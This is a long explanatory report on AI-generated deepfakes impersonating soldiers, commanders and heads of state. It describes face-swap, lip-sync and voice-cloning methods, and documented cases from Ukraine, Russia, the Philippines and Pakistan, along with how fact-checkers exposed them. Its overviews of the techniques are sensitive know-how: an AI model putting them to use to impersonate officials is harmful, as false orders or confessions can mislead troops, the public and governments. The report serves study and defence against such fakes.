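# Synthetic media impersonating military and security personnel as a national security threat

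## What does it mean to fake a soldier or a commander?

People now use AI to make video, images and audio of soldiers, commanders, security officials and heads of state doing and saying things they never did. Some of these fakes copy a real person, as in the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his troops to surrender. Others show soldiers who never existed. Governments and researchers treat both as a matter of national security because troops could obey a false order, or a government could respond to a provocation that never happened, and take irreversible action before anyone exposes the fake.

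### Synthetic media and deepfakes

Synthetic media are video, images or audio that an AI system has generated or altered. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*, quotes a similar definition from President Biden's executive order on AI, which also included text and covered whatever is "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI." The word "significantly" matters because nearly every photograph now passes through some software. The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, treats cropping, colour correction and noise removal as ordinary editing. Replacing a face, or inserting a person into a video so that its meaning changes, goes beyond ordinary editing.

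Deepfakes are the subset of synthetic media that make a real, identifiable person appear to say or do something they did not. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos, made with face swaps, of people who had not consented. Academic usage has stayed close to that origin. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 826 papers, with manual review of the 120 cases where the model's reasoning did not match its answer. Of the 659 papers that offered a definition, 95 percent described transferring one person's identity onto another, and only about 6 percent included wholly invented people.

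Others use the word more loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) applies it to any realistic AI forgery. The EU's AI Act also defines it broadly, as AI content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include whatever could plausibly exist, so a generated soldier with no real counterpart falls within the definition, but a dragon, or an elephant driving a car, does not. The definition does not require that the maker intend to deceive anyone.

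An invented soldier is therefore a deepfake in EU law. In ordinary usage he is only synthetic media, because a deepfake uses a real person's likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice). This matters in practice because a real person can come forward and say the video is false, but nobody can do that for a soldier who does not exist.

### How the techniques work

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body in an existing video. The pose, expression, lighting and background stay the same. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method, which used a neural network with one encoder and two decoders. The encoder compresses any face into a short numerical description, and each decoder learns to rebuild one person's face from such descriptions. To make the swap, the maker encodes a frame of the person in the video and sends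 the description to the other person's decoder, which draws the other person's face with the expression from the frame. The maker had to train the network again for every pair of people, which required a varied set of pictures of both.

Many newer methods work on anyone's face. In a common design, a face-recognition network converts a photograph into a set of numbers that represents the face, and the generator uses those numbers to redraw each frame. *GaussianSwap* (2026), which builds a moving 3D model of the head, needs only one photograph and one video. Someone could make a particular civilian appear in uniform with just a picture from a social media account and a clip of a real soldier.

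In reenactment, the target keeps their own face and a performer supplies the movements. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked in TREAD, a system built at Northwestern University for research on terrorism. A performer first recorded a video of 15 to 20 minutes. The researchers added a good headshot and an audio recording of the target, then trained the model for several hours. The same performer could then make the target appear to say anything. In the researchers' demonstration, a dead Islamic State militant, Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, appears to deliver a speech that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, actually gave. Hardware for such work might cost no more than $10,000.

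Lip-sync is a smaller intervention that fits a speaker's mouth to a new voice track. *UniSync* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes portrait animation, which generates a whole talking head from a still photograph, from dubbing, which redraws the mouth in a real video. If dubbing software repaints only a patch around the mouth, the patch may not match the skin and light around it, but if it regenerates the whole frame, the hair and background drift. Fan and colleagues train their model on full frames, then restore the original picture outside the mouth and blur the join. Another method, *SyncAnyone* (2025), takes any video and any audio.

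Fan and colleagues also note that most lip-sync models train on close-up footage with a fixed camera and even lighting, and do worse on less controlled footage. This limits their use in film dubbing but hardly hinders faking a general, whose public appearances are largely briefings from behind a lectern.

Cloning a voice now takes very little recorded speech. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a speech model from the French company Mistral, needs a clip of only 3 to 30 seconds. It divides the clip into 12.5 slices per second and stores each slice as 37 codes, one for what the speaker is saying and 36 for how it sounds. From those codes and a new text, the model predicts the codes for new speech in the same voice, and a decoder turns them into sound. Native speakers who compared cloned voices blind preferred it to a commercial rival, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, in 68.4 percent of cases. Mistral has released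 the trained model for download under a non-commercial licence, which is unlikely to deter an intelligence service.

People can generate a fake soldier from a text prompt without footage of anyone. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence agency armasuisse, explains the process. During training, developers add random noise to images step by step, and the model learns to remove it. The model can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture. A text encoder, which turns a written description into numbers, steers the model towards a picture that matches the description, such as "a tired soldier in a trench". Video is harder because the face, light and movement must stay consistent from one frame to the next. Makers still work largely by trial and error, rewriting the prompt until they get a usable result.

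Inserting a person into real footage used to require marking by hand where the new figure should stand and move. *OmniInsert* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, removed that step. The user supplies a real video, one or more reference images of the person to add, and a sentence describing what that person should do. The researchers trained the model by erasing people from real clips and having it put them back. In a user study, participants preferred its results overall 68 percent of the time, against 23 percent for the commercial tool Kling and 9 percent for Pika. The researchers designed it for film and advertising, but a user could just as well start with a battlefield clip.

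A finished fake often combines several of these. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis et al., 2026) notes that a full impersonation has to match voice and lips, and that makers usually finish by blending edges, matching colours and compressing the file for a given platform. These finishing steps also hide many of the traces a detector would look for.

### Five kinds of fake

It helps to sort the fakes by whom they show and how they reach their audience.

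1. A named leader or commander. The maker alters genuine footage of a president or general, or puts the face on a performer, and usually clones the voice too. Public figures supply the raw material themselves, in interviews, livestreams and military briefings.
2. A borrowed face: the likeness of a real civilian on a supposed soldier. Friends and relatives may recognise the person at once. Everyone else sees an ordinary soldier with no name to check.
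3. An invented soldier, who corresponds to no real individual. A text prompt is enough to make one.
4. Composite footage: genuine battlefield video into which the maker has inserted soldiers, flags or actions. These are awkward to debunk, since the streets and ruins are real and an analyst who checks the location will find that it matches.
5. A private call or message in an official's name. In the summer of 2025 somebody used AI to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and tried to reach foreign ministers, a senator and a governor by text, voicemail and the messaging app Signal, as Alabama Daily News reported. The Washington Times (2025) lists a similar impersonation of the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Meier mentions a fake video call to the Turkish arms maker Baykar in the name of Ukraine's prime minister.

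The first four kinds depend on circulation, and the more widely a video spreads, the more likely it is that someone competent to judge it will see it. A private call reaches one person, who may have only a few seconds to decide whether the voice is real.

### Before AI, and what AI changed

Forgery and staging in war are much older than synthetic media. Photographers arranged and retouched scenes in the First World War. Meier suspects that a British official picture of relaxed soldiers in a captured German trench was staged, and finds signs of a doctored sky in an Australian photograph from Passchendaele. In 1939 SS men in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany, which gave Berlin a pretext for invading Poland. During the Cold War the KGB leaked forged US reports that called for using nuclear weapons on the territory of NATO members, which caused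 widespread anger. US intelligence wrote to East Germany's foreign customers in the name of the East German trade ministry, saying that it could take no more orders. The East Germans denounced the forgery, but they had to write to every customer because they did not know who had received it.

All of these operations needed people, props or access, such as uniforms, a radio station or a convincing letterhead. AI has made these less necessary. Meier observes that a maker no longer needs a scene, a camera, a skilled photographer or good light, and that a single image takes seconds. Every change to a prompt produces a different picture, so a maker can repeat one message in many forms, and people tend to believe what they see repeatedly. Reverse image search catches fakers who recycle old pictures, but it can't expose newly generated ones. In early 2025 the remaining bottleneck was that a person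 had to pick out the usable results.

Language was once a reliable giveaway in foreign propaganda, but Voxtral TTS now generates speech in nine languages, and *X-Voice* (2026) reproduces a cloned voice in 30, whether or not the original speaker knows them. Realism has also improved quickly. Meier wrote in March 2025 that convincing images beyond simple portraits were still hard to make; by the summer of 2026, Gazis and colleagues were describing systems that turn a text prompt into "hyper-realistic" video. Even the earlier images could deceive people. In one experiment that Meier cites, 1,276 participants misjudged about half of 96 synthetic images, roughly what guessing would produce.

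### Four audiences

Such a fake could do harm through its effect on a side's own troops, its public, allied and enemy governments, or the analysts who try to establish what is happening. Byman and colleagues give the fullest account of what might go wrong with each. They were listing possibilities, at a time when the Zelensky video was almost the only wartime case, and they expect that deepfakes will often fail.

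For troops, the obvious danger is a false order to retreat or lay down arms. A subtler fake might show commanders laughing at the dead or calling the war lost, so that soldiers stop trusting their leaders. A picture of enemy soldiers raising a flag in a city could persuade its defenders that the position had already fallen. Warning soldiers about fake orders also carries a risk, because they may then hesitate over a genuine one. Meier's closest historical parallel involved no AI. In 2014 the Islamic State flooded social media with footage of its convoys as it advanced on Mosul. The footage made its forces look larger than they were and may have helped to paralyse the Iraqi defenders, though how much it contributed is a matter of conjecture.

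Armies depend on the public for recruits, money and morale. Fake videos of soldiers looting, abusing civilians or running away could weaken support for the war. Invented soldiers work well for this because the maker only has to suggest that the army behaves this way.

A fake that shows a leader sneering at an ally's casualties might strain an alliance, as the KGB's forged nuclear reports did. A fake "intercepted" plan of attack might give an enemy an excuse to strike first, or frighten it into doing so. False quotations fed a real dispute in 2017, when several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar after hackers spread invented remarks attributed to its emir.

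Synthetic media can overwhelm analysts as well as deceive them. Much of their work now draws on open-source intelligence, which is public material such as social media video and satellite images. Byman and colleagues worry about a single dramatic clip that arrives in a crisis and is hard to ignore. While an analyst stops to verify it, less careful people will offer their own assessments. Meier worries that an opponent could flood a channel with images until nobody can find anything reliable in it, or hide one genuine and damaging picture, such as one of an air defence battery whose position has leaked, among hundreds of false ones. Both problems delay the decisions that depend on analysts, and a commander may have to act before the analysis is finished.

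## What happened when leaders and commanders were faked?

Six deepfakes from 2022 to 2025 left a clear enough record to compare. They impersonated the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the Philippines, Ukraine's top general and security council secretary, and the spokesman of Pakistan's armed forces. Nobody has documented a surrender, mutiny or attack that resulted from any of them. Some still reached television or newspapers, and how they got there seems to have mattered more than how convincing they looked.

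### Zelensky orders a surrender, March 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a video of about a minute appeared to show Zelensky at the presidential lectern, telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. He also seemed to announce that he had resigned and fled Kyiv, according to *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) by DFRLab, a disinformation research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Reuters' *Deepfake footage purports to show Ukrainian president capitulating* (2022) described the fake as badly edited and widely ridiculed. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reported that the lip-sync was passable, but viewers quickly noticed that the accent was off and that the head and voice seemed unnatural.

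Hackers broke into the national television channel Ukraine 24 and replaced the scrolling text on a live news programme with appeals, in Zelensky's name, to stop fighting. They also briefly placed the video on the station's website. The same day, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel called Operational posted the video file. The creation time in the file's metadata was just two hours before the post, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). This suggests that the channel had the file early, but not who made it. The message was then promoted on VKontakte, a Russian social network controlled by Kremlin allies.

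Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022) recalled that Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communication publicly warned on 2 March that the enemy might be preparing a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering. Military intelligence also released a video that month on how states could use deepfakes to spread panic. When the fake appeared, Ukraine 24 announced that it had been hacked, and Zelensky posted his own video minutes later, calling the fake a childish provocation. Mind Matters (2022), quoting Wired, adds that Facebook and YouTube took the clip down. Twitter removed copies posted to deceive and left up those shared to expose the fake.

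Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels soon conceded that the video was fake but claimed it had led some Ukrainian troops to surrender. DFRLab reported this claim but named no soldier or unit that had surrendered, and the channels had an obvious reason to invent it. Some commenters in Russia did not believe the denial and decided that Zelensky had posted the video himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

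### Putin declares martial law, June 2023

On 5 June 2023, television and radio stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast an emergency address by a man who looked and sounded like Vladimir Putin. Bloomberg's *Hackers faked Putin TV speech of attack on Russia, Kremlin says* reported that he called his listeners "brothers and sisters", told them that Ukrainian forces with NATO weapons had invaded at four that morning, and declared martial law in the Belgorod, Bryansk and Kursk regions. He also announced a general evacuation of the three regions, according to DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023), and warned that a general mobilisation would follow.

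Hijacked stations, including Radio Mir, broadcast the whole fake Putin address in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, where it "briefly dominated" the airwaves, according to Semafor's *Putin deep fake broadcast in parts of Russia declares martial law*. Many more people may have seen or heard this fake by accident than saw the Zelensky video on a news website, but there is no audience figure to confirm this.

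The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied the address the same day and said authorities had regained control of the networks. Regional governments told residents that hackers wanted to sow panic and that there was no reason for concern, according to The Moscow Times (2023). They would have said this even if people were preparing to leave, so it is weak evidence that everyone stayed calm, but nobody reported an evacuation.

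Peskov did not name the hackers, and Bloomberg found no indication of who they were. The journalist Matthew Luxmoore noted at the time that the broadcast coincided with Ukrainian counter-offensives in the east and south, and that televisions in Crimea had reportedly shown Ukrainian propaganda the day before. If Ukraine was responsible, its hackers used much the same method that pro-Russian hackers had used fifteen months earlier against the television channel Ukraine 24.

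### Zaluzhny calls for a coup, November 2023

In the first of three fakes, General Valery Zaluzhny, then commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, appears to accuse Zelensky of having killed his assistant, predict that he will be next, and blame the president for the failed counter-offensive. He urges civilians to protest and soldiers to disobey their commanders and enter Kyiv. A real appeal of this kind would have started a military coup during a war.

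This time the clip spread without a hack, first appearing on the Russian Telegram channel Radio Trukha at 8:33 p.m. on 7 November, Kyiv Post reported, citing the Ukrainian outlet Babel. It then moved to Georgian and Russian-language Facebook accounts and to Russian websites, according to Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi’s Ouster*. Some posts also claimed that the defence minister had begun proceedings to dismiss the general.

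At 2:16 a.m., less than six hours after the first clip, another Telegram channel posted a sequel in which the fake Zaluzhny complains that the media have, as expected, dismissed his appeal as a deepfake and Russian propaganda. The makers had planned for the debunking, and the sequel gave viewers who believed the first clip a reason to disregard fact-checkers. A third clip was out by 9 November, and Andrii Yusov of Ukrainian military intelligence said the aim was to demoralise Ukrainian society, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Deepfakes with Ukraine's army chief* (2023).

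The Ukrainian fact-checker StopFake called the first video a high-quality fake. DFRLab considered it an advance on the Zelensky video but still noted awkward gestures and expressions. The makers tried again early in 2024, when the press was reporting Zaluzhny's removal. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propagandists spread fresh fake news*, they took a genuine address that he had given for Armed Forces Day in December, changed the colours, blurred the background, and had him call once more for a march on the capital. No unit marched on Kyiv after either video.

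### Danilov gloats over a massacre, March 2024

On 22 March 2024 gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. Within hours the Russian channel NTV, owned by the state-controlled energy company Gazprom, broadcast what looked like a Ukrainian television interview with Oleksii Danilov, secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. In it he seemed to say that Moscow was having a lot of fun. In *Moscow attack*, the BBC called the broadcast perhaps the "most startling" piece of disinformation by Russian state media after the attack.

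Danilov had not appeared on that programme. The makers had joined footage from two interviews and laid a new voice over it. NewsGuard (2024), a company that tracks false claims in the news, found that both interviews predated the attack. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told the BBC's fact-checking team that the voice seemed to be a clone.

The clip also spread on social media. The Telegram channel of Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television network, presented it as indirect confirmation that Ukraine was involved, and NewsGuard counted 46,000 views of the post. NTV's audience must have been far larger. Independent journalists traced the source footage before the end of the month, but their work probably reached few of the people who had watched the clip on NTV.

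The fake's effect is hard to isolate because it supported a story the Kremlin was already telling. *How disinformation is supporting Kremlin's narrative that blames Ukraine*, from the European fact-checking network EDMO, lists it among several false stories that Ukrainian leaders had claimed responsibility for the attack. Putin himself was saying that the attackers had help waiting across the Ukrainian border, which Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, later contradicted. Russian state media would almost certainly have blamed Ukraine without the clip, but the clip gave them what looked like a confession.

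### Marcos orders an attack on China, April 2024

In the Philippine case, a YouTube video played an imitation of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s voice over a slideshow of Chinese vessels in the South China Sea, where the two countries' ships often confront each other. The voice said that Filipinos could not be allowed to come to more harm from China's actions, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Audio deepfake’ of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China*. The video was meant to convince listeners that the president had ordered the armed forces to act.

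Two YouTube accounts, both named Dapat Balita News, carried the clip. Police cybercrime investigators found that each had around 127,000 subscribers, according to Atlas News' *Pro-Duterte group or individual likely behind deepfake audio of Philippine president* (2024). The number of people who listened could be very different.

On 23 April the Presidential Communications Office warned the public about the recording and insisted that no such directive existed. *Palace warns vs Marcos deepfake audio ordering military action* (2024) carried the warning the next day. The clips came down within days, but fact-checkers were still dealing with a video reel of the same fake voice on 10 May. VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte’s ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with China treason FAKE* (2024) reported that the faked audio also called an alleged "gentlemen's agreement" between Marcos's predecessor,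 Rodrigo Duterte, and China's Xi Jinping treasonous.

The recording set off a police inquiry and a dispute over who had made it. The government blamed a "foreign actor", according to the South China Morning Post's *Philippines says ‘foreign actor’ behind Marcos Jnr deepfake urging military action*. Atlas News suspected supporters of Duterte, but also reported that the managers of a linked Facebook page were in Pakistan, which doesn't fully fit either theory. Zagrusvon (2025) notes in *Escalation Risk in the 2024 Marcos Audio Deepfake Crisis in the Philippines* that the authorities treated the recording as a national-security concern. There is no sign that Philippine forces or Beijing took it for a real order.

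### Pakistan's spokesman admits losses, May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and each side made claims about the other's aircraft that outsiders could not check. On 8 May an AI-manipulated video appeared in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, seemed to promise transparency and then confirm the loss of two JF-17 fighters, switching partway from English to Urdu. The Quint's *AI-Manipulated Clip Viral as Pakistan Confirming Shooting Down of JF-17 by India* transcribed the speech.

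The makers had spliced invented passages into a real news conference from that Thursday, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. Indian accounts spread the fake on X, Facebook and YouTube. One X user added it to a running tally of Pakistani losses that also listed an F-16, several missiles and more than 30 drones.

Newspapers then picked it up. The Times of India reported the admission and later deleted the passage, but Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, found the old text in Google's cached copy. More than one newsroom made the mistake, judging by the title of Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*. The claim was easy to believe that evening, when NDTV, a large Indian broadcaster, was separately reporting, from unnamed sources, that an Indian missile had brought down a Pakistani F-16.

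At least one account that follows open-source intelligence flagged the video as altered on the day it appeared. Pakistan's state broadcaster also issued a rebuttal. On 9 May, Chatterjee (2025) published confirmation from Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist at Berkeley, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*. Alt News found that the lips did not match the words, which a suspicious viewer could have noticed by watching the full 97 seconds.

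This case did the clearest harm of the six. During a war between two nuclear powers, professional journalists told their readers that the enemy had admitted a defeat. The false report lasted hours, and there is no evidence that either government acted on it.

### From confessions to calls for peace, 2025 and 2026

Similar fakes of Indian commanders soon followed. On 9 August 2025 India's air chief, A.P. Singh, said that his forces had shot down at least five Pakistani fighters in May. *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (The Week, 2025) reported that within two days an X account that promotes Pakistani propaganda had posted a fake in which he admitted losing six jets and a Heron drone. The Indian government's press office debunked it. That same month Pakistani users shared a fake of India's army chief conceding the loss of six jets and 250 soldiers, according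 to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In September a new version had him conceding the loss of four Rafales, according to Dawn's *Viral video does not show Indian army chief*. Dawn debunked both.

A fake can also mislead someone it wasn't obviously made for. In January 2025 Andrey Isayev, an experienced politician in Russia's parliament, complained on state television that Donald Trump had rudely threatened Putin and reminded him of the fate of Libya's Muammar Qaddafi. Isayev had not checked whether the threat was real, and Voice of America's *Trump's 'make peace or die' message to Putin is deepfake* showed that it came from a deepfake.

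Ukraine has faced a steady supply of these fakes. One clip carried the logos of Ukrainian television and appeared to show Zelensky ordering a withdrawal from the town of Avdiivka. Ukrinform's *Fake video* traced the footage to his daily address of 31 October 2023, the last time he had worn the same grey T-shirt. Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* reported on another clip, which its promoters credited to a Turkish outlet, that appeared to show Zaluzhny's successor, Oleksandr Syrskyi, discussing kickbacks to a US senator.

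In the most recent of these cases, from August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). A lawmaker can't order a brigade to retreat, and most Ukrainians would not know every member of parliament's face or voice as well as Zelensky's. But a real politician might call for talks, which makes such a fake much more plausible than one of a president announcing that he has fled. The view count doesn't measure how many viewers were Ukrainian or how many believed the videos.

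### The cases side by side

| Case | What people saw or heard | Delivery | Known spread | Denial | Traceable consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky, March 2022 | Order to surrender | Hacked TV ticker and website, then Telegram and VKontakte | No total | Minutes after the station announced the hack | Ridicule; an unsupported Russian boast of surrenders |
| Putin, June 2023 | Invasion, martial law, evacuation | Hijacked TV and radio | Several border regions | Same day | Officials had to reassure residents |
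| Zaluzhny, November 2023 | Call for mutiny and a march on Kyiv | Telegram, then Facebook and websites | No total | Within two days | None |
| Danilov, March 2024 | Gloating over a terrorist attack | Russian national television, then Telegram | 46,000 views of one post; TV audience unknown | Before the end of the month | Propaganda for a claim the Kremlin already made |
| Marcos, April 2024 | Order to act against China | YouTube slideshow with a cloned voice | Two accounts with about 127,000 subscribers each | Advisory on 23 April | Takedown, police inquiry, dispute over authorship |
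| Chaudhry, May 2025 | Admission that Pakistan lost two jets | X, Facebook, YouTube, then news outlets | No total | Flagged the same day, debunked the next | False news reports, which the outlets later deleted |
| Ukrainian lawmakers, August 2026 | Calls for surrender and talks | Telegram | About 130,000 views in two weeks | Timing unknown | None known |

### Did delivery matter more than realism?

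How far these fakes spread probably depended more on who carried them than on how well they were made. The Zaluzhny clips were better made than the Zelensky video, but they seem to have stayed on Telegram, Facebook and partisan websites, while the clumsy Zelensky fake became news around the world within a day. NTV played Danilov's cloned voice over old footage to a national audience. Journalists published the claim in the Chaudhry video despite its visible faults. The Zelensky, Danilov and Chaudhry fakes all reached people through channels or newspapers they already used for news.

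The sample in this comparison is tiny, and nobody measured the audiences in the same way. It's also biased, because reporters will cover a hacked television station even if the fake is laughable. The table would miss a superb fake that sat on an obscure Telegram channel, or one that fooled people so thoroughly that nobody ever exposed it. These cases show only that a poor fake can spread widely if it has a good carrier. A good fake with a good carrier might do much worse damage, but nobody has yet documented that combination.

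Hijacking a station and persuading a newsroom also have different aftermaths. The owner of a hijacked station wants the fake off the air at once, and the audience can tell from the hack that something is wrong. Ukraine 24 and the Russian networks regained control the same day. When a newsroom chooses to publish a fake, the correction depends on its editors. The Times of India deleted its text, which is less useful to readers than a notice that the story was false. A channel such as NTV, whose owners want the story to be true, has little reason to correct it.

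The cases also differ in what the audience was meant to do. The fakes of Zelensky, Putin, Zaluzhny and Marcos gave orders or called for action. Obeying would have been dangerous, and a soldier who sees an order to surrender on a website can ask his commander whether it's real. The fakes of Danilov and Chaudhry were confessions aimed at Russian and Indian viewers respectively. Those viewers risked nothing by believing them, the confessions seemed to confirm what national media were already saying, and only an enemy official whom the viewers had no reason to trust could authoritatively deny them. This helps explain why these were the two fakes that news organisations in the hostile country repeated.

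DFRLab concluded, from evidence up to April 2024, that AI fakes had not yet fooled a broad audience and did no better than older tricks, such as genuine footage in a false context. It cited a clip, made without AI, in which actors in Ukrainian uniforms appeared to fire at a woman and child. The Chaudhry video a year later is the best reason to revise that conclusion, though only a little, because the impersonation lasted a few hours and the error ended within the week.

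### Did the warning help?

Ukraine's announcement of 2 March 2022 is the one clear example here of prebunking, which means warning an audience about a false message before it arrives. People who have heard that a fake surrender may be coming already have an explanation when an odd-looking video turns up, and don't need to wait for one from an official. The warning was also unusually specific, since Ukraine named the person and the message two weeks in advance.

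Gregory told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the warning and Zelensky's quick reply had helped to slow the video's spread in the West. He also worried that degraded copies could keep circulating elsewhere, and the Russian commenters who thought that Zelensky had changed his mind support that concern. His judgement was informed, but he made it on the day, and nobody can test what would have happened without the warning. The fake was poor, the platforms removed it, and the president was alive, in office and able to answer within minutes. Any one of these might have been enough to make it fail. The faked Putin address also came to nothing, with no comparable public warning on record, which complicates the case for prebunking.

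Prebunking also has a drawback. Farid warned in 2022 that the next time the president went on television, some people might wonder whether it was real, and a government that keeps telling its citizens to expect fakes will encourage that doubt. The Zaluzhny sequel shows that fakers can use the same tactic by warning their audience that a debunking is coming.

The evidence for a fast denial is somewhat better, if only because it's possible to see what happened before each fake was challenged. Zelensky denied the surrender within minutes, before any credible news organisation could report it as fact. In the Pakistani case someone flagged the fake on the same day, but newspapers still printed it, so even a delay of hours mattered. Speed matters most before the first newsroom publishes. After that, officials have to counter every copy, and the fake Marcos audio was still circulating more than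 two weeks after the Philippine authorities issued their advisory.

A president has the camera, press office and familiar face needed to deny a fake quickly, but a video of an invented soldier has no real subject who could deny it. One such AI video, in which a Ukrainian soldier asks whether his sacrifice is necessary, drew more than 915,000 views after a Facebook page posted it on 7 May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). That is about seven times the count for the two lawmakers.

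## What is known about the fake Ukrainian and Polish soldiers?

In November 2025, fake videos of weeping and surrendering Ukrainian soldiers spread across Europe. Some of the soldiers had never existed, and others had the face of a Russian streamer. Russian forces were then closing in on Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in eastern Ukraine that they had been trying to take for more than a year. Similar fakes kept appearing through 2026, and in July some showed Polish soldiers. Fact-checkers have shown convincingly that the best-known clips are fake but have had much less success finding out who made them, although Ukrainian officials blame Russia without reservation.

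### The Pokrovsk wave

Some of the clips showed crowds of men in Ukrainian uniform walking through mud with their hands on their heads. On 5 November an X user posted several and wrote that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were surrendering in Pokrovsk. In *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk Do NOT Show Real-Life*, a report for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2025) noted that the clips carried an AI tool's watermark and that Ukraine denied any mass surrender.

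In the other common type, a young man weeps into a phone camera and begs not to go to the front. The most widely shared of these shows a man in the back of a military vehicle who says he is 23, has been mobilised and is on his way to Chasiv Yar, a city known for heavy fighting. Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es (2025) found it on X in at least 13 languages by 6 November. Most of the posts they examined had no Community Note, a correction that X users can attach to misleading posts. One copy on a Hungarian account had at least 1.8 million views, according to DW's *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025). Other videos from the wave reached the website of a Russian weekly and a Serbian tabloid, according to an AFP report in Prothom Alo, *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*.

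In the same report, AFP noted that some of the clips of crying soldiers carried the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Some also appeared to use the faces of Russian livestreamers.

Fact-checkers traced the crying conscript to a TikTok account called @fantomoko, which had posted dozens of similar clips. Most had only a few thousand views when DW looked, but two had more than 800,000 each, one had more than 1.5 million and the most popular had more than 2.1 million. Someone who can generate a clip like this from a one-sentence prompt can post many of them without knowing in advance which will spread.

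### The streamers' faces

The Italian fact-checking site Open identified the weeping conscript's face as that of Kussia88, a streamer from St Petersburg with more than 1.3 million Twitch followers. DW reached the same result with a facial recognition search. On Telegram, Kussia88 responded sarcastically to suggestions that he was involved, without confirming or clearly denying it. He did not answer DW's questions.

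The face of Aleksei Gubanov, a Russian YouTuber and critic of Putin who lives in New York, appears in several of the account's clips. He told DW that he had "absolutely no connection" to the videos and that somebody had made them with AI without his consent. He also warned his audience that the clips were serving Russian propaganda. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* names a third streamer, known as T2X2, whose face the makers used.

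Streamers' faces are convenient to borrow because streamers talk straight into a camera for hours, the same pose the fake soldiers take. But fact-checkers can look for the real person, and Gubanov's denial established that the clips using his face were fake. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an investigation by AFP's German-language fact-checkers, reports that disinformation makers increasingly prefer generated faces or models from stock-photo libraries, partly to avoid lawsuits and quick deletion. Others blur the speaker's face or put him in a mask.

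### How fact-checkers exposed the clips

The Sora logo was the quickest clue where it survived. Several clips on @fantomoko still had it, and Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Viral video of crying Ukrainian soldier sent to front lines is fake*, reported for Euronews that the detection company Sensity had found signs of Sora in other clips after someone had removed the logo. Myth Detector found that some Facebook users believed even videos with the logo were real, and reported that X's chatbot, Grok, was wrongly telling people that the footage was not AI-generated.

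When fact-checkers could not find a logo, they examined the equipment. Sensity noted that the rail and screws on the conscript's helmet did not match military models and that it had no velcro panels. A Ukrainian soldier told Euronews that the headset cable also looked wrong. Open and Myth Detector's *Video Fabrication Is Circulating, Falsely Showing a 23-Year-Old Ukrainian Soldier Crying* identifies the gear as probably an airsoft model, made for a game played with replica guns. Sensity found Latin letters that resembled Cyrillic on another soldier's jacket. Full Fact's *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* describes errors visible only in motion, such as a camouflage pattern that shifts when the man raises his hands and a button on his helmet that changes shape.

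Errors were easier to find in the surrender scenes because generators make more mistakes with crowds. Myth Detector found fused fingers and the wrong number of hands for the people shown. AFP spotted a headless soldier jumping in the background of one clip and a man with his leg in plaster walking easily out of Pokrovsk in another. Some posts mixed generated clips with older, genuine photographs of captured soldiers, so a viewer who checked only the photographs would have found real prisoners.

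Fact-checkers also relied on the conscript's age, 23. Ukraine lowered its minimum draft age for men from 27 to 25 in April 2024, so it could not legally have mobilised him. This discredits his story, but a 23-year-old could still be in Ukrainian uniform, because Ukrainians under 25 can volunteer. Since February 2025 the army has offered one-year contracts with bonuses to those aged 18 to 24.

The conscript's speech was weaker evidence that the clip was fake. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien write that he speaks Ukrainian, and language experts told them that his pronunciation of "Chasiv Yar" sounded unnatural. But Malashenko, returning to the clip in 2026, says he speaks Russian. Neither the pronunciation nor the use of Russian would prove much alone, because many Ukrainian soldiers speak Russian.

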